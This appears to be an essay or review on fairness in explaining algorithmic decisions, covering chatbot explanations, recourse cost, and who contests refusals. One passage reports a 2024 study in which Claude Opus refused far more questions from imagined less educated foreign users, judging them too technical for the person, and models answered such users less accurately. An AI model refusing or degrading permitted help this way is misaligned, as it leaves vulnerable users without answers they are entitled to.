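The experiment had 316 participants. Some used the full chatbot, some used a version that stopped after the third step, and others received only the explanation. Those with a chatbot used it to explore two sample applicants, then took the test without it. The table shows the share of correct answers among people who saw a feature attribution.

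| Help with the explanation | Questions the explanation answers | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that points out the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also gives another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The full chatbot more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised. People also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. The results were similar for people who saw a different explanation, a curve showing how the score would change with one factor.

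Some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the task. People with a chatbot took about 16 minutes on average to complete the study, compared with 10 minutes for those without one. But the two chatbot groups took almost the same time, so time does not explain why the full version worked better than the one that only pointed out limits.

A more important limitation is that participants had to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each sample applicant before they could continue. This may have made them think harder than usual, whereas a refused borrower at home could stop after one question. If confident people with free time ask more questions, a chatbot could raise average understanding but also widen the gap between users. Xuan and colleagues do not report who gained most, so their results don't show whether the gap narrowed, widened or stayed the same.

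There is weaker evidence that conversation-like explanations teach people about AI in general. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) compared explanations of a self-driving car's decisions, including some that answered common questions. People who received these answers with a standard explanation had a median score of 68 on a test of AI knowledge, compared with 64 in the baseline condition. The study was small, and the difference across all four conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0518).

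### Whether language models answer everyone equally well

A chatbot could also create an ability gap by giving some people worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined how the quality of a user's English affects language models' responses. They used a model to translate real requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They varied five aspects of the writing, including content, vocabulary and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

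More fluent requests generally received better answers. Raising one aspect of a request by one level was associated with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of answer quality. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the worst to the best on a single aspect would be associated with an improvement of 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large was associated with an improvement of 0.21 points. The answers rarely repeated a request's spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to share its weaknesses in organisation or vocabulary.

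These figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with explanations. Zhou and colleagues tested writing tasks, such as drafting and editing text, and used simulated rather than real non-native English. Another model graded the answers, and its grades correlated moderately (0.55) with those of human judges. Part of the effect may be unavoidable, because a request with poorly developed ideas gives a model less information. A chatbot that relies on separate software for its calculations, as Xuan and colleagues' does, should give Ruth the same numbers whatever her English is like, but it could still misunderstand her question and explain the wrong thing.

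Ruth could write in her first language instead of English, but this might not help. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that language models' answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Because a language model also graded the answers, the researchers checked whether bias against some languages explained the lower scores. They translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers were in fact worse.

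Models' answers may also depend on information about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed a short description of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which newer models have long since replaced. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate for users with less education and for non-native English speakers than with no description. The differences were smaller on science questions, where GPT-4's decline for less educated users was not statistically significant.

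Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. In some refusals, it said the question seemed too technical for the person's background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions contained stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the effect, and current models may behave differently. But a lender has somewhat similar information about its customers. If Ruth's bank gave a chatbot access to her application, it could see her job and address before she asked anything, and her first message would show how well she writes English.

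## Can people act equally well on the same advice?

Even applicants who understand the advice they receive may find it hard to follow. Researchers measure this difficulty as recourse cost, the effort of making the changes that would lead to approval. Popoola and Sheppard require in their Axiom 4 that this cost not differ systematically between protected groups. If c(x) is the cost for applicant x, and E[c(x) | A = a] is the average cost in group a, then for any two groups a and b,

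E[c(x) | A = a] ≈ E[c(x) | A = b].

The formula does not specify how to calculate c(x). Many studies use the distance between the real application and an altered one that would be approved. This distance is easy to compute but can differ greatly from the effort needed to make the changes.

### From individual advice to equal cost

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) limited the search for counterfactuals to changes the applicant can make, so the software never recommends becoming younger or giving up a doctorate. It picks the easiest permitted change that leads to approval. If no permitted change works, the person has no recourse. The software can also list several alternatives. In a hypothetical example, a refused applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from 3,250 to 1,000 dollars, or open both a savings account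 and a retirement account.

In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict accurately while keeping refused members of each group, on average, equally far from the boundary between refusal and approval. They object when one business owner is advised to double her net worth and an owner from another group is advised to take an inexpensive course. But they dropped the requirement that the recommended changes be ones each person can make, so members of a group could be close to the boundary and still have no way to cross it.

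Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to individuals. They define recourse as fair to a person if it would have taken the same effort had that person belonged to another group, allowing for whatever else in their life would have changed as a result. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler, 2022) notes that this approach allows remedies in society as an alternative to modifying the model.

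### Equal distance is not equal effort

Suppose two applicants from different groups both have 56 points at Ruth's bank, and the bank advises both to save 2,000 dollars more. One can save 500 dollars a month and needs 4 months, while the other can save 100 dollars a month and needs 20. A measure that counts only the change in the input gives 2,000 dollars for both, so it shows no difference between them.

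The same thing can happen with groups. If 80% of refused applicants in group A save at the faster rate and 20% at the slower one, and the shares are reversed in group B, the average wait is 7.2 months in group A and 16.8 in group B, although the average distance is 2,000 dollars in both. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring changes in percentiles, so that a rise in savings counts for more if it takes the applicant past more people. This makes savings and income easier to compare, but it still treats the same rise as equally difficult for two applicants who start from the same amount, even if one saves faster.

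*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) adds time to the measure, so the total cost is the cost of the change plus λ times the wait, where λ is the weight given to waiting. This weight may also vary between applicants, since someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a setback. Beretta also suggests a time limit, which suits loans better because people often need the money by a certain date. With a limit of 12 months, saving 2,000 dollars is an option only for the faster saver. Beretta would call advice fair only if it remained fair under every possible limit. This test is strict because two groups could have the same average wait and still differ in how many people finish within a year.

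Some changes also cost money. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of advising every rejected student to retake a standardised test. This is a much larger burden for students who can't pay for tutoring and several attempts.

Changing one input can change others. Ruth would pass with 4,000 dollars more in yearly income, but only if the raise came from her current employer. If she changed jobs to get it, she would gain four points for income but lose the one point she has for her year in her current job, and end up with 59. A measure that treats inputs as independent would not account for this.

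Accounting for such effects requires a causal model, and the advice then depends on which model is used. Beretta simulated loan applicants and compared how much different changes raised their credit scores for the same effort. Education raised scores more than income did (0.181 against 0.137), so software that ignored how long changes take might recommend a degree to someone who needs a loan this year. In an earlier causal model that Beretta examined, education had no effect (0.000) and income had the largest (0.058).

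Averages can also leave out the people who are worst off. Suppose every refused applicant in one group needs 4 months to qualify, while in another group half need 4 months and the rest have no way to qualify. The average among people who have recourse is 4 months in both groups. Raimondi and colleagues therefore report the share of people with recourse alongside the ratio of average effort.

Software usually applies the same list of permitted changes to everyone, so it can miss limits that apply only to some people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a simulation in which 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants had a privileged profile of what they could change. The paper warns that ignoring individual limits may leave some groups with ineffective advice, which existing fairness studies would not detect. The researchers chose these percentages,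 so the simulation cannot show how common such differences are.

Somebody has to decide how much each kind of effort counts. A lender has the data but also an interest in making its advice look easy to follow. Beretta would let applicants judge for themselves, using sliders that show how the model responds to each change. In one example, an applicant finds that asking for a smaller loan is not enough, but gets approval after also changing the loan's duration. Beretta has not yet tested the tool with users and expects that many inputs could tire or confuse them, so it may work best for people who already understand such systems. Applicants know their own rent better than any lender does, but an auditor who compares groups needs a common unit, and months are a reasonable choice for advice about savings.

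### Who needs the advice

Even a good measure of effort can hide a difference between groups if it covers only refused applicants. Suppose a bank refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another, and each refused applicant needs 10 months to qualify. The average effort among refused applicants is 10 months in both groups, so Axiom 4 holds on that measure. But the average across all applicants is 2 months in one group and 4 in the other. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply the average effort by the share of the group that the model refuses.

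They pay particular attention to refused applicants who would have repaid, because these people have to make changes to correct for the model's mistake. "Social burden" is the average cost for these applicants, multiplied by the share of qualified applicants whom the model refuses. A bank would struggle to calculate it without repayment records for the people it refused.

Barrainkua and colleagues tested a training method that gives extra weight to qualified people who would need to make large changes to reverse a rejection. In a comparison of racial groups on a standard income dataset, using one of three methods of searching for advice, the burden on the worst-off group, measured as a distance, fell from 4.56 to 3.01. The gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because the better-off group gained even more. Judging by the gap alone would favour the original model, even though both groups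 were worse off under it.

In the same experiments, the researchers applied a standard correction that is supposed to give qualified men and women the same chance of approval. They report that the gap fell to zero because the corrected model approved practically nobody of either sex. Axiom 4 also allows equality that benefits no one, since a lender could satisfy it by making recourse harder for the group that finds it easier.

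### Advice that expires

The same advice is less reliable for people who need longer to follow it, because a bank may replace its model before they finish. If there is a 2% chance each month that the advice stops working, the faster saver, who needs 4 months, has a 92% chance of finishing in time. The slower saver, who needs 20 months, has a 67% chance.

Advice can stop working even if the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) that inflation and other trends can change applicants' circumstances while they are carrying out the advice. In their simulations, existing methods, including those designed to cope with uncertainty, failed more often as these trends grew stronger. Their own method did better by forecasting the changes, but it depends on a good forecast.

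Advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose people with savings accounts tend to repay their loans because careful people are more likely to open accounts. If a bank advises every rejected applicant to open one, having an account will become a weaker sign of carefulness, and a retrained model will give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) finds that common methods often produce advice of this kind, because they recommend changing inputs that do not cause repayment. Advice can also stop working when a lender has a fixed number of loans to give, because the standard for approval rises as other applicants improve. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon and Radanović (2025) design advice to stay valid for a set period under such competition.

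The usual remedy is a safety margin, such as advising people to save 3,000 dollars instead of 2,000. This adds 2 months for the faster saver and 10 for the slower one, so the difference between them grows from 16 months to 24. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. In most settings, advice that more often stayed valid after model updates also came with larger differences in burden between groups. The paper's explanation is that the safest advice tends to make people resemble typical approved applicants, who mostly come from the majority.

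Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share the work of keeping advice valid. When a lender updates its model, it could train several equally good ones and use the one under which the most past advice still holds. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models approves her is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 50% and three models, the chance is 87.5%.

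In practice the lender can use only one model for everybody, and a model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. Even so, choosing among 10 models kept more advice valid in the experiments, and choosing among 100 kept even more, without increasing the differences between groups. Having a choice of models helped little when almost none of the advice would otherwise have stayed valid.

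A lender could also promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions by a certain date, whatever model it uses by then. This would protect applicants better, but some might receive loans they were no longer likely to repay. The date matters too, since a one-year promise would be useless to the slower saver.

### Whether the explanation is at fault

A lender can object that it did not cause these differences. It sent both savers the same accurate letter, and one of them needs five times as long because of her wages and rent. If regulators held lenders responsible for such gaps, lenders might stop giving advice, which would leave everyone worse off.

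The gap alone does not make the letter faulty, but the lender or its software chose to recommend savings when other changes would also have led to approval. At Ruth's bank, each additional year in the same job adds one point, the same as 500 dollars of savings. An applicant with 56 points could therefore qualify by saving 1,500 dollars and staying in her job for another year.

| Advice | Faster saver | Slower saver | Difference |
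|---|---|---|---|
| Save 2,000 | 4 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| Save 1,500 and stay in the job for a year | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| A choice of either | 4 months | 15 months | 11 months |

The slower saver would get the extra point anyway if she stayed in her job, but a letter that mentions only savings leaves out the fact that she could reapply five months sooner. Recommending only the combined change would produce the smallest gap, mainly by making the faster saver wait longer. Offering both options is better for the slower saver and no worse for the faster one. The bank can still send them the same letter, but they would have to work out which option suits them.

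In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) provide evidence that the choice of advice matters beyond this example. They generated 3,357 counterfactuals from five datasets, using three types of model and three ways of searching for advice. The search method significantly affected the gap in distance between groups (p = 0.014). Advice to resemble the nearest approved applicant in the data did worst for disadvantaged groups, while a method that builds new combinations of changes brought the gap close to zero.

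The type of model made no significant difference, but the p-value was 0.058 and there were only five datasets, so this is weak evidence that model type doesn't matter. Cavus and Yardimci also measured distance rather than effort, so they would have recorded no gap between the two savers. Their study supports the claim that lenders can influence recourse gaps through their choice of software, but not that this choice can remove differences in time or money.

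Making approvals fairer did not reliably help either. Two of the three corrections that Cavus and Yardimci tried increased the average gap in distance, one of them from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both figures are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the savings example, the bank's choice of advice accounts for 5 of the 16 months. Even with the better letter, the bank could reduce the other 11 only by changing its points table or its loans. Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that such changes lower the standard for disadvantaged people, because it rests on the assumption that the original standard was right. Their reply is fair if the table undervalues people who save slowly but repay reliably. But if the table predicts repayment equally well for both groups, the remaining gap reflects differences in wages and wealth, and a savings subsidy might do more to close it than a new model.

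## Who contests decisions, and who wins?

Ruth needs the bank to reverse its decision rather than give her advice. For that to happen, she has to notice the wrong debt in her file, find out where to report it, file a complaint and win. People who give up before filing do not appear in the bank's records, so a bank that studies only the complaints it receives can miss a large difference between groups in how often people give up.

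### How equal success rates can hide a threefold gap

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 60% notice the error and half of them complain. In group B, 40% notice and a quarter of them complain. The bank reverses its decision in 40% of complaints from either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice the error | 600 | 400 |
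| File a complaint | 300 | 100 |
| Win | 120 | 40 |
| Still wrongly refused | 880 | 960 |

Group A gets three times as many decisions reversed as the other group, because its members are 1.5 times as likely to notice an error and, once they notice one, twice as likely to file a complaint. An auditor who looked only at complaints might still call the process fair, because complaints succeed at the same rate in both groups.

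If people in group B noticed errors as often as people in group A, 60 of them would win instead of 40. If they noticed errors only as often as they do now but filed complaints at group A's rate, 80 would win. Reversing more of the decisions that people complain about would help both groups but widen the difference between them. If the bank reversed 80% of those decisions, 240 people in group A and 80 in group B would win.

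Success rates can also make the process seem to favour people who find it hard to complain, because they may do so only when their case is overwhelming. If group B won 60% of its complaints, its members would still have only 60 decisions reversed, compared with 120 for group A.

People who notice an error have to find the right office before they can file a complaint. Of the 300 people in group B who notice an error but do not file, perhaps 200 don't know where to complain, and 100 know where but are afraid to. A clearer letter could help the first 200 but would do little for those who are afraid.

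### Why people with good grounds may not complain

Popoola and Sheppard claim that marginalised people contest decisions less because of their social position, citing a 2024 paper by Menon and colleagues. Searches by title and author find no such paper. The closest match, *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* by Menon, Omar and colleagues, is a position paper on what designers of explanations can learn from informed consent in medicine. The claim therefore needs other evidence.

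Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed 29 people near Chennai, India, and 15 around Boston. The Indian applicants belonged to the Irula, an Indigenous community, and wanted deeds to land where they could build homes. The American applicants wanted to get or keep public housing or help with rent. The researchers also spoke to officials, lawyers and people who help applicants. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, but governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions.

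Some people never learned that there was anything to contest. One woman in the Boston area checked on her application for about ten years, then discovered on a visit that the housing authority had removed her from the waiting list. Staff told her to reapply. Applicants generally had ten days to answer the authority's letters, which is difficult for someone in a homeless shelter who does not check their mail regularly. At her own discretion, one employee waited a few extra days in such cases and used Google Translate for applicants she knew did not speak English.

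Others knew about a decision but were afraid to challenge it. Women in one Indian village said that, unlike educated people, "we can't speak well or courageously". In another village, residents said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. The Indian applicants were still willing to complain, especially as a group. In Boston, some immigrants, people who spoke little English and people with cognitive impairments were reluctant to appeal.

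One immigrant from El Salvador appealed, with a case manager's help, after the housing authority refused her priority status, and she won. When the researchers asked whether she knew why the authority had refused her, she said she still didn't understand. She also said she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anyone. So people can contest a decision successfully without understanding it, and winning once does not necessarily make them willing to try again.

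Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but rarely enough. Their study gives better evidence of why people hold back from contesting decisions than of how often they do. It had no comparison group of wealthier applicants, and the researchers recruited many participants through lawyers, case managers and a charity, so people with no help are probably underrepresented.

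### Records of who appeals

Researchers can use property tax records to compare groups. Local assessors in the United States estimate each home's value, often with statistical models, and owners who think the estimate is too high can appeal. The studies do not examine whether automation affects appeals.

*Analyzing Property Tax Appeals for Systemic Bias* (McLaughlin, 2021) examined whether poor and minority taxpayers in North Carolina appeal as often as wealthy and white ones and, separately, whether they do as well when they appeal. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) found that minority homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got a smaller reduction if they won. In the invented example, the groups differed only before the bank considered their complaints, but in Cook County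 they also differed afterwards.

Avenancio-León and Howard also compared neighbours across the country, within areas of about 1,200 people. Relative to market price, the average minority homeowner's assessment was 5 to 6% higher than a nonminority neighbour's. If two houses on a street would each sell for 300,000 dollars and the nonminority owner's house is assessed at that price, the minority owner's would be assessed at about 315,000 to 318,000. At a tax rate of 2%, that adds 300 to 360 dollars a year to the minority owner's bill.

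This difference appeared at all levels of income, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain it. Assessors are also unlikely to have deliberately set higher values for minority owners, since most probably do not know an owner's race. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments cause the tax burden to fall*, a summary for a wider audience, argues that the difference between neighbours comes from appeals. This is plausible, but the researchers' evidence on appeals comes from one county. If they are right, appeals have made the tax less equal, although they are meant to correct errors.

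*Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* reports two field experiments on the reasons for the racial gap in appeals. In a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners, a lack of information and a belief that the system discriminates both contributed to the gap. The other was a correspondence study, in which researchers send officials similar requests from people who seem to belong to different groups. Assessors were less likely to help minority homeowners who wanted to appeal.

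These results partly support Popoola and Sheppard's claim. Perceived discrimination can stop people from contesting, and a better explanation may not change that. But lack of information also matters, and a letter can provide information. The assessors' behaviour is another problem, because two people with the same letter may get different answers when they call the office for help.

Patients rarely appeal when health insurers refuse their claims. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US federal marketplace for individual policies, refused about 85 million claims for care within their own networks, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The totals do not separate automated refusals from those by staff, or show which groups appealed.

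Appeal rates may be low even if patients are able to appeal, because many refusals may be correct and a patient may be able to fix a missing form without an appeal. The stated reasons for refusals do not show whether this explains the low rate. Becker's *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates* reports that 36% of the refusals fell under an unspecified "other" category, 25% were administrative, and only 5% were for lack of medical necessity. *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023*, KFF's analysis of 2023 data, found that insurers often uphold their decisions when people do appeal.

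Still, appeals this rare cannot correct many errors. If 5% of the 85 million refusals were wrong, there would be 4.25 million errors, compared with at most 850,000 appeals. Even if every appeal concerned an error and succeeded, four fifths of the errors would remain unless someone corrected them in another way.

### What recipients say they need

None of this evidence comes from people who received an explanation of an algorithmic decision. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although its case was hypothetical. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each read an invented letter in which their city accused them of renting illegally, warned of a possible fine of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The letter mentioned an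 AI system based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

Participants also received an information sheet with a feature attribution. It showed, for example, that their street code had added 3.87 to their risk and an anonymous report had added 2.5. One participant said, "Don't give me these numbers." All of them wanted to know why the city had flagged them, which the scores did not explain. They wanted to know what they had supposedly done wrong, so that they could work out whether they had broken a rule, had a licence that the city had missed, or had received the letter by mistake.

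What else they wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. People who knew little were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not see how this would help them object. Those who knew more asked about the data, with privacy and bias in mind. Only people with experience of research or work on fairness in AI wanted to challenge things like how developers had built the system. The same information sheet would therefore give some people more grounds for complaint than others. In *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, a thesis project on helping people new to AI contest such systems, Schmude (2025) also identifies adapting explanations to different people and settings as a difficulty.

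Many participants wanted an independent person with legal and technical knowledge to help them, and they generally preferred a human reviewer to an automated one. They also agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose. One thought employees should contest the system's output before sending anyone a letter.

All 21 interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree. If they expected to need help, people with less education may need more, though the interviews cannot show this. A few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it. Some objected to the system only after reading the sheet, so people who receive a similar one at home may contest decisions less than these interviews suggest.

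### Helpers and advocates

Karusala and colleagues found in their interviews that helpers made a difference at every step. The coordinators of the Indian charity came from Irula communities themselves. They went door to door to find out which families lacked documents, prepared applications and went with people to government offices. They kept copies of applications and asked officials to sign and date them at each follow-up, so nobody could claim the application had never arrived.

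Helpers in Boston often had to wait for people to come to them or for referrals from other agencies. The housing authority's refusal letters included information on the right to appeal and on legal services, but people did not always make contact. Free legal help was also scarce, and most organisations focused on people about to lose their homes rather than on refused applicants, so people who already know a lawyer have an advantage. One applicant, whom the authority had twice accused of not answering its letters, volunteered for a legal service and could bring in its lawyers, city councillors and the news media.

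Lawyers also know how to present a case. A tenant facing the loss of housing assistance might tell a hearing that they are sorry and it won't happen again. A lawyer would say that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor will reassess their medication to prevent another incident. A tenant may have a right to "reasonable accommodation" of a disability without knowing the term. Agencies are not supposed to require people to use it, but some do not respond until they hear it. A hearing officer told the researchers that her decisions rested on the law rather than on how people came across. That may be true, but an officer can apply the law correctly to the facts she hears and still miss a defence that nobody has raised.

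In the Indian case, the lawyer's position mattered as much as his knowledge. The charity's coordinators and their manager had repeatedly failed to get utilities connected in one village. The lawyer then spoke to the local leader, who immediately set up a water connection. The lawyer said this worked because he could credibly threaten to go to court.

These examples suggest that people's ability to contest a decision depends partly on the supply of helpers, which a lender or agency could increase. They do not show how much a helper improves someone's chance of winning, because helpers may choose stronger cases and people who seek help may be more determined. Karusala and colleagues propose that a decision system could ask applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them. Applicants would then not have to find an advocate themselves, though someone would still have to pay for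 enough advocates.

### Complaining together

A group can protect its members from retaliation and draw attention that one person would not get. In the Indian district, the senior official repeatedly refused widows' benefit cards to several women whose husbands had disappeared, because they had no death certificates. The women then went to the official's office together, the media took notice, and they received their cards right away.

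The students who protested against the UK's A-level algorithm used the same approach. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) notes that some carried signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me." Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study also thought a group would have a more feasible route to challenging the system itself, although they would first try to clear up their own cases. By comparing cases, a group could find a pattern of errors that isn't visible in any single letter.

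Refused borrowers and tenants may need someone to bring them together. A lawyer in Boston was preparing a case against a screening algorithm that landlords used to reject tenants, sometimes apparently without good reason. The lawyer found rejected tenants through housing charities and helped them with their own refusals. This let the legal team investigate which applications the tool accepted and whether landlords and the screening company responded to appeals.

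Collective complaints are most useful when many people have the same problem. If a credit agency failed to record thousands of repayments, a joint complaint could correct Ruth's debt along with everyone else's, but if only her entry is wrong, she has nobody to complain with.

### Reviewing decisions without a complaint

An institution can also look for errors itself. Suppose the bank in the invented example checks its decisions before sending any letters and catches half of the errors in each group, leaving 500 people wrongly refused in each. If they notice, file and win at the same rates as before, 60 people in group A and 20 in group B win, and 440 and 480 remain wrongly refused. The difference between the groups falls from 80 people to 40, even though group B is no better at contesting.

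The benefit depends on which errors the check finds. A bank that compares its files with other lenders' records will catch more errors for applicants who have borrowed from those lenders. If the check caught 60% of the errors in group A and 30% in group B, 352 people in group A and 672 in group B would still be wrongly refused, a far larger difference than with no check.

Karusala and colleagues suggest asking applicants for more information when a decision is close to the threshold. They take the idea from letters in which the Boston-area housing authority invites applicants to respond before it refuses them over a criminal record. Ruth was only four points short, so her bank could have asked her to confirm her debts before deciding. This spares people from filing an appeal, but they still have to read the letter, notice the error and reply in time. An official told the researchers that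 few people responded to the housing authority's letters, and wondered whether the letters had arrived.

Reviews by staff also cost money. Yurrita and colleagues point out that agencies often adopt algorithms because they are short of resources, and that the savings on initial decisions may not cover the cost of handling appeals. Staff reviews could reduce the number of appeals by catching errors early, but only if reviewers question the system's output, since approving whatever it suggests only delays the decision.

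### AI tools that draft appeals

Language models can turn a few notes into a formal appeal and may supply a legal term, such as "reasonable accommodation", that an applicant does not know. This could replace some of the work lawyers do, at little or no cost to the user. It could also help people who are nervous about speaking to officials, although a letter does not remove the risk of retaliation.

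There is little evidence on who uses these tools to contest decisions, so it is unclear whether they narrow or widen the gap between groups. In the invented example, suppose a drafting tool led everyone who noticed an error to file a complaint, and the bank still reversed 40% of the contested decisions. Group A would win 240 reversals and group B 160, so the ratio between them would fall from 3 to 1.5, but the difference would still be 80. If only group A used the tool, it would win 240 reversals and group B would win 40.

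Drafting tools mainly help people who already suspect an error. A chatbot given Ruth's refusal letter could suggest that she check her debts, but it could not detect that the figure was wrong unless she gave it her credit report and told it what she had repaid. Less fluent users may also get worse drafts, since Zhou and colleagues found that language models tend to give better answers to more fluent requests.

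The calculation also assumes that the bank would keep reversing 40% of decisions, but a sudden rise in complaints could lead to longer waits, less careful reviews or automated replies. People who still wrote their own complaints would face the same delays without benefiting from the tools. An institution that ignores complaints from people without lawyers may also ignore better-written ones, because a well-written letter doesn't carry a lawyer's threat of going to court.

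## What should be equal: the explanation, the ability or a minimum?

A bank that wants to narrow gaps in how well people can understand, contest and act on its decisions must decide whether it may send different explanations to different people, and whether a smaller gap is always an improvement. The equal-treatment and equal-ability views can imply opposite answers to the first question, and the second is hard to answer on the equal-ability view.

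### Whether equal ability requires equal attributions

Popoola and Sheppard claim that attribution parity is necessary but not sufficient for epistemic fairness. The mechanisms they describe, such as framing, advice that some people cannot afford to follow and fear of complaining, explain how groups can receive the same attributions and still differ in their ability to understand, contest or act on a decision. This supports the claim that parity is not sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary, which would mean that groups that receive different attributions can never be equally able.

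People can be equally able to understand, contest and act on a decision even when their explanations contain different attributions. Suppose a bank's model subtracts one point for each 1,000 dollars of debt from applicants in Paul's group, but two points from applicants in Ruth's group. One applicant from each group owes 5,000 dollars, and the bank accurately tells them by letter that debt lowered their scores by 5 and 10 points respectively. If both can understand their letters, spot errors and work out what repaying their debts would achieve, they are equally able, even though the model is unfair.

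Equalising the attributions without changing the model would make things worse. If the software reported the average of 7.5 points to both applicants, each would expect to gain 3 points by repaying 2,000 dollars, but one would gain 2 and the other 4. A lawyer who compared the letters would also no longer see the double standard, so the applicant from Ruth's group would be less able to contest it.

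Popoola and Sheppard could reply that the bank should correct its model, after which accurate attributions would match. The bank should correct it, but because the model discriminates, not because people cannot use their letters. Their position would be easier to defend if it treated attribution parity and equal ability as separate requirements that a fair system must meet. This fits their presentation of the five axioms together as minimal requirements for any system that explains high-stakes decisions. Unequal attributions could also serve as a warning sign if groups with different attributions usually differ in ability too, which researchers could test.

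### When one letter cannot serve both groups

Separate requirements can conflict. Suppose a bank can write to applicants in English or Spanish, and the groups differ in their first language.

| Letter | Paul's group understands | Ruth's group understands |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 40% |
| Spanish | 20% | 80% |

Sending everyone the same letter, whether English or Spanish, leaves a large gap in understanding between the groups. If Paul's group gets the English letter and Ruth's group gets the Spanish one, 80% of each group will understand their letter. But applicants with identical finances then receive different letters depending on their group, which breaks conditional invariance if the language is part of the explanation.

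The bank could satisfy both requirements with a lottery. If it sent the English letter to a random 60% of each group and the Spanish letter to the rest, 56% of each group would understand their letter. But both groups would be better off if the bank matched the letters to the groups.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the same group does worse with every available letter. Suppose 80% of Paul's group and 50% of Ruth's group understand the bank's standard letter, while 90% of Paul's group and 80% of Ruth's understand an improved one. The bank can equalise understanding at 80% by sending the improved letter only to Ruth's group, but Paul's group would then get a letter it understands less well than the one Ruth's group receives.

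This is true whenever one group would understand any letter better than the other group would. If Paul's group and Ruth's group understand their own letters equally well, Paul's group would have understood the letter sent to Ruth's group better than its own. Tailoring can help both groups when they need different things, but in cases like this one it produces equality only by giving the group that understands more a less clear letter than it could have received.

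Popoola and Sheppard do not settle whether explanations may be tailored to different groups. Their definition requires explanations to be equally distributed across groups, but they endorse "group-aware explanation design" in healthcare because patients differ in health literacy.

### Same content, different presentation

One possible solution is to require the same content for everyone and let the presentation vary. The English and Spanish letters could report identical attributions and so satisfy attribution parity. On this approach, two letters have the same content if a careful reader could answer the same questions from either.

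Translation, large print and audio versions usually pass this test, but simplification often fails it. If a letter stated that Ruth's debts took 9 points off her score and that she was 4 points short, she could work out that removing an outdated 4,000 dollars of debt would be enough. A plainer version, "Your debts counted heavily against you", would be easier to read, but she could not work this out from it.

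The distinction also fails when people need different kinds of explanation. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, only managers who rated their AI literacy high did better with a feature attribution. A bank that gave some applicants attributions and others counterfactuals would be changing the content. Advice may also have to differ in content, because applicants who save slowly may need to hear about a different route to approval from those who save quickly. Varying the presentation therefore helps most with understanding a decision and least with acting on it.

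A bank could avoid choosing by sending everyone every version, with a plain summary first and the details and alternatives after it. Everyone would then receive the same explanation, but some would have to find the part useful to them in a much longer document.

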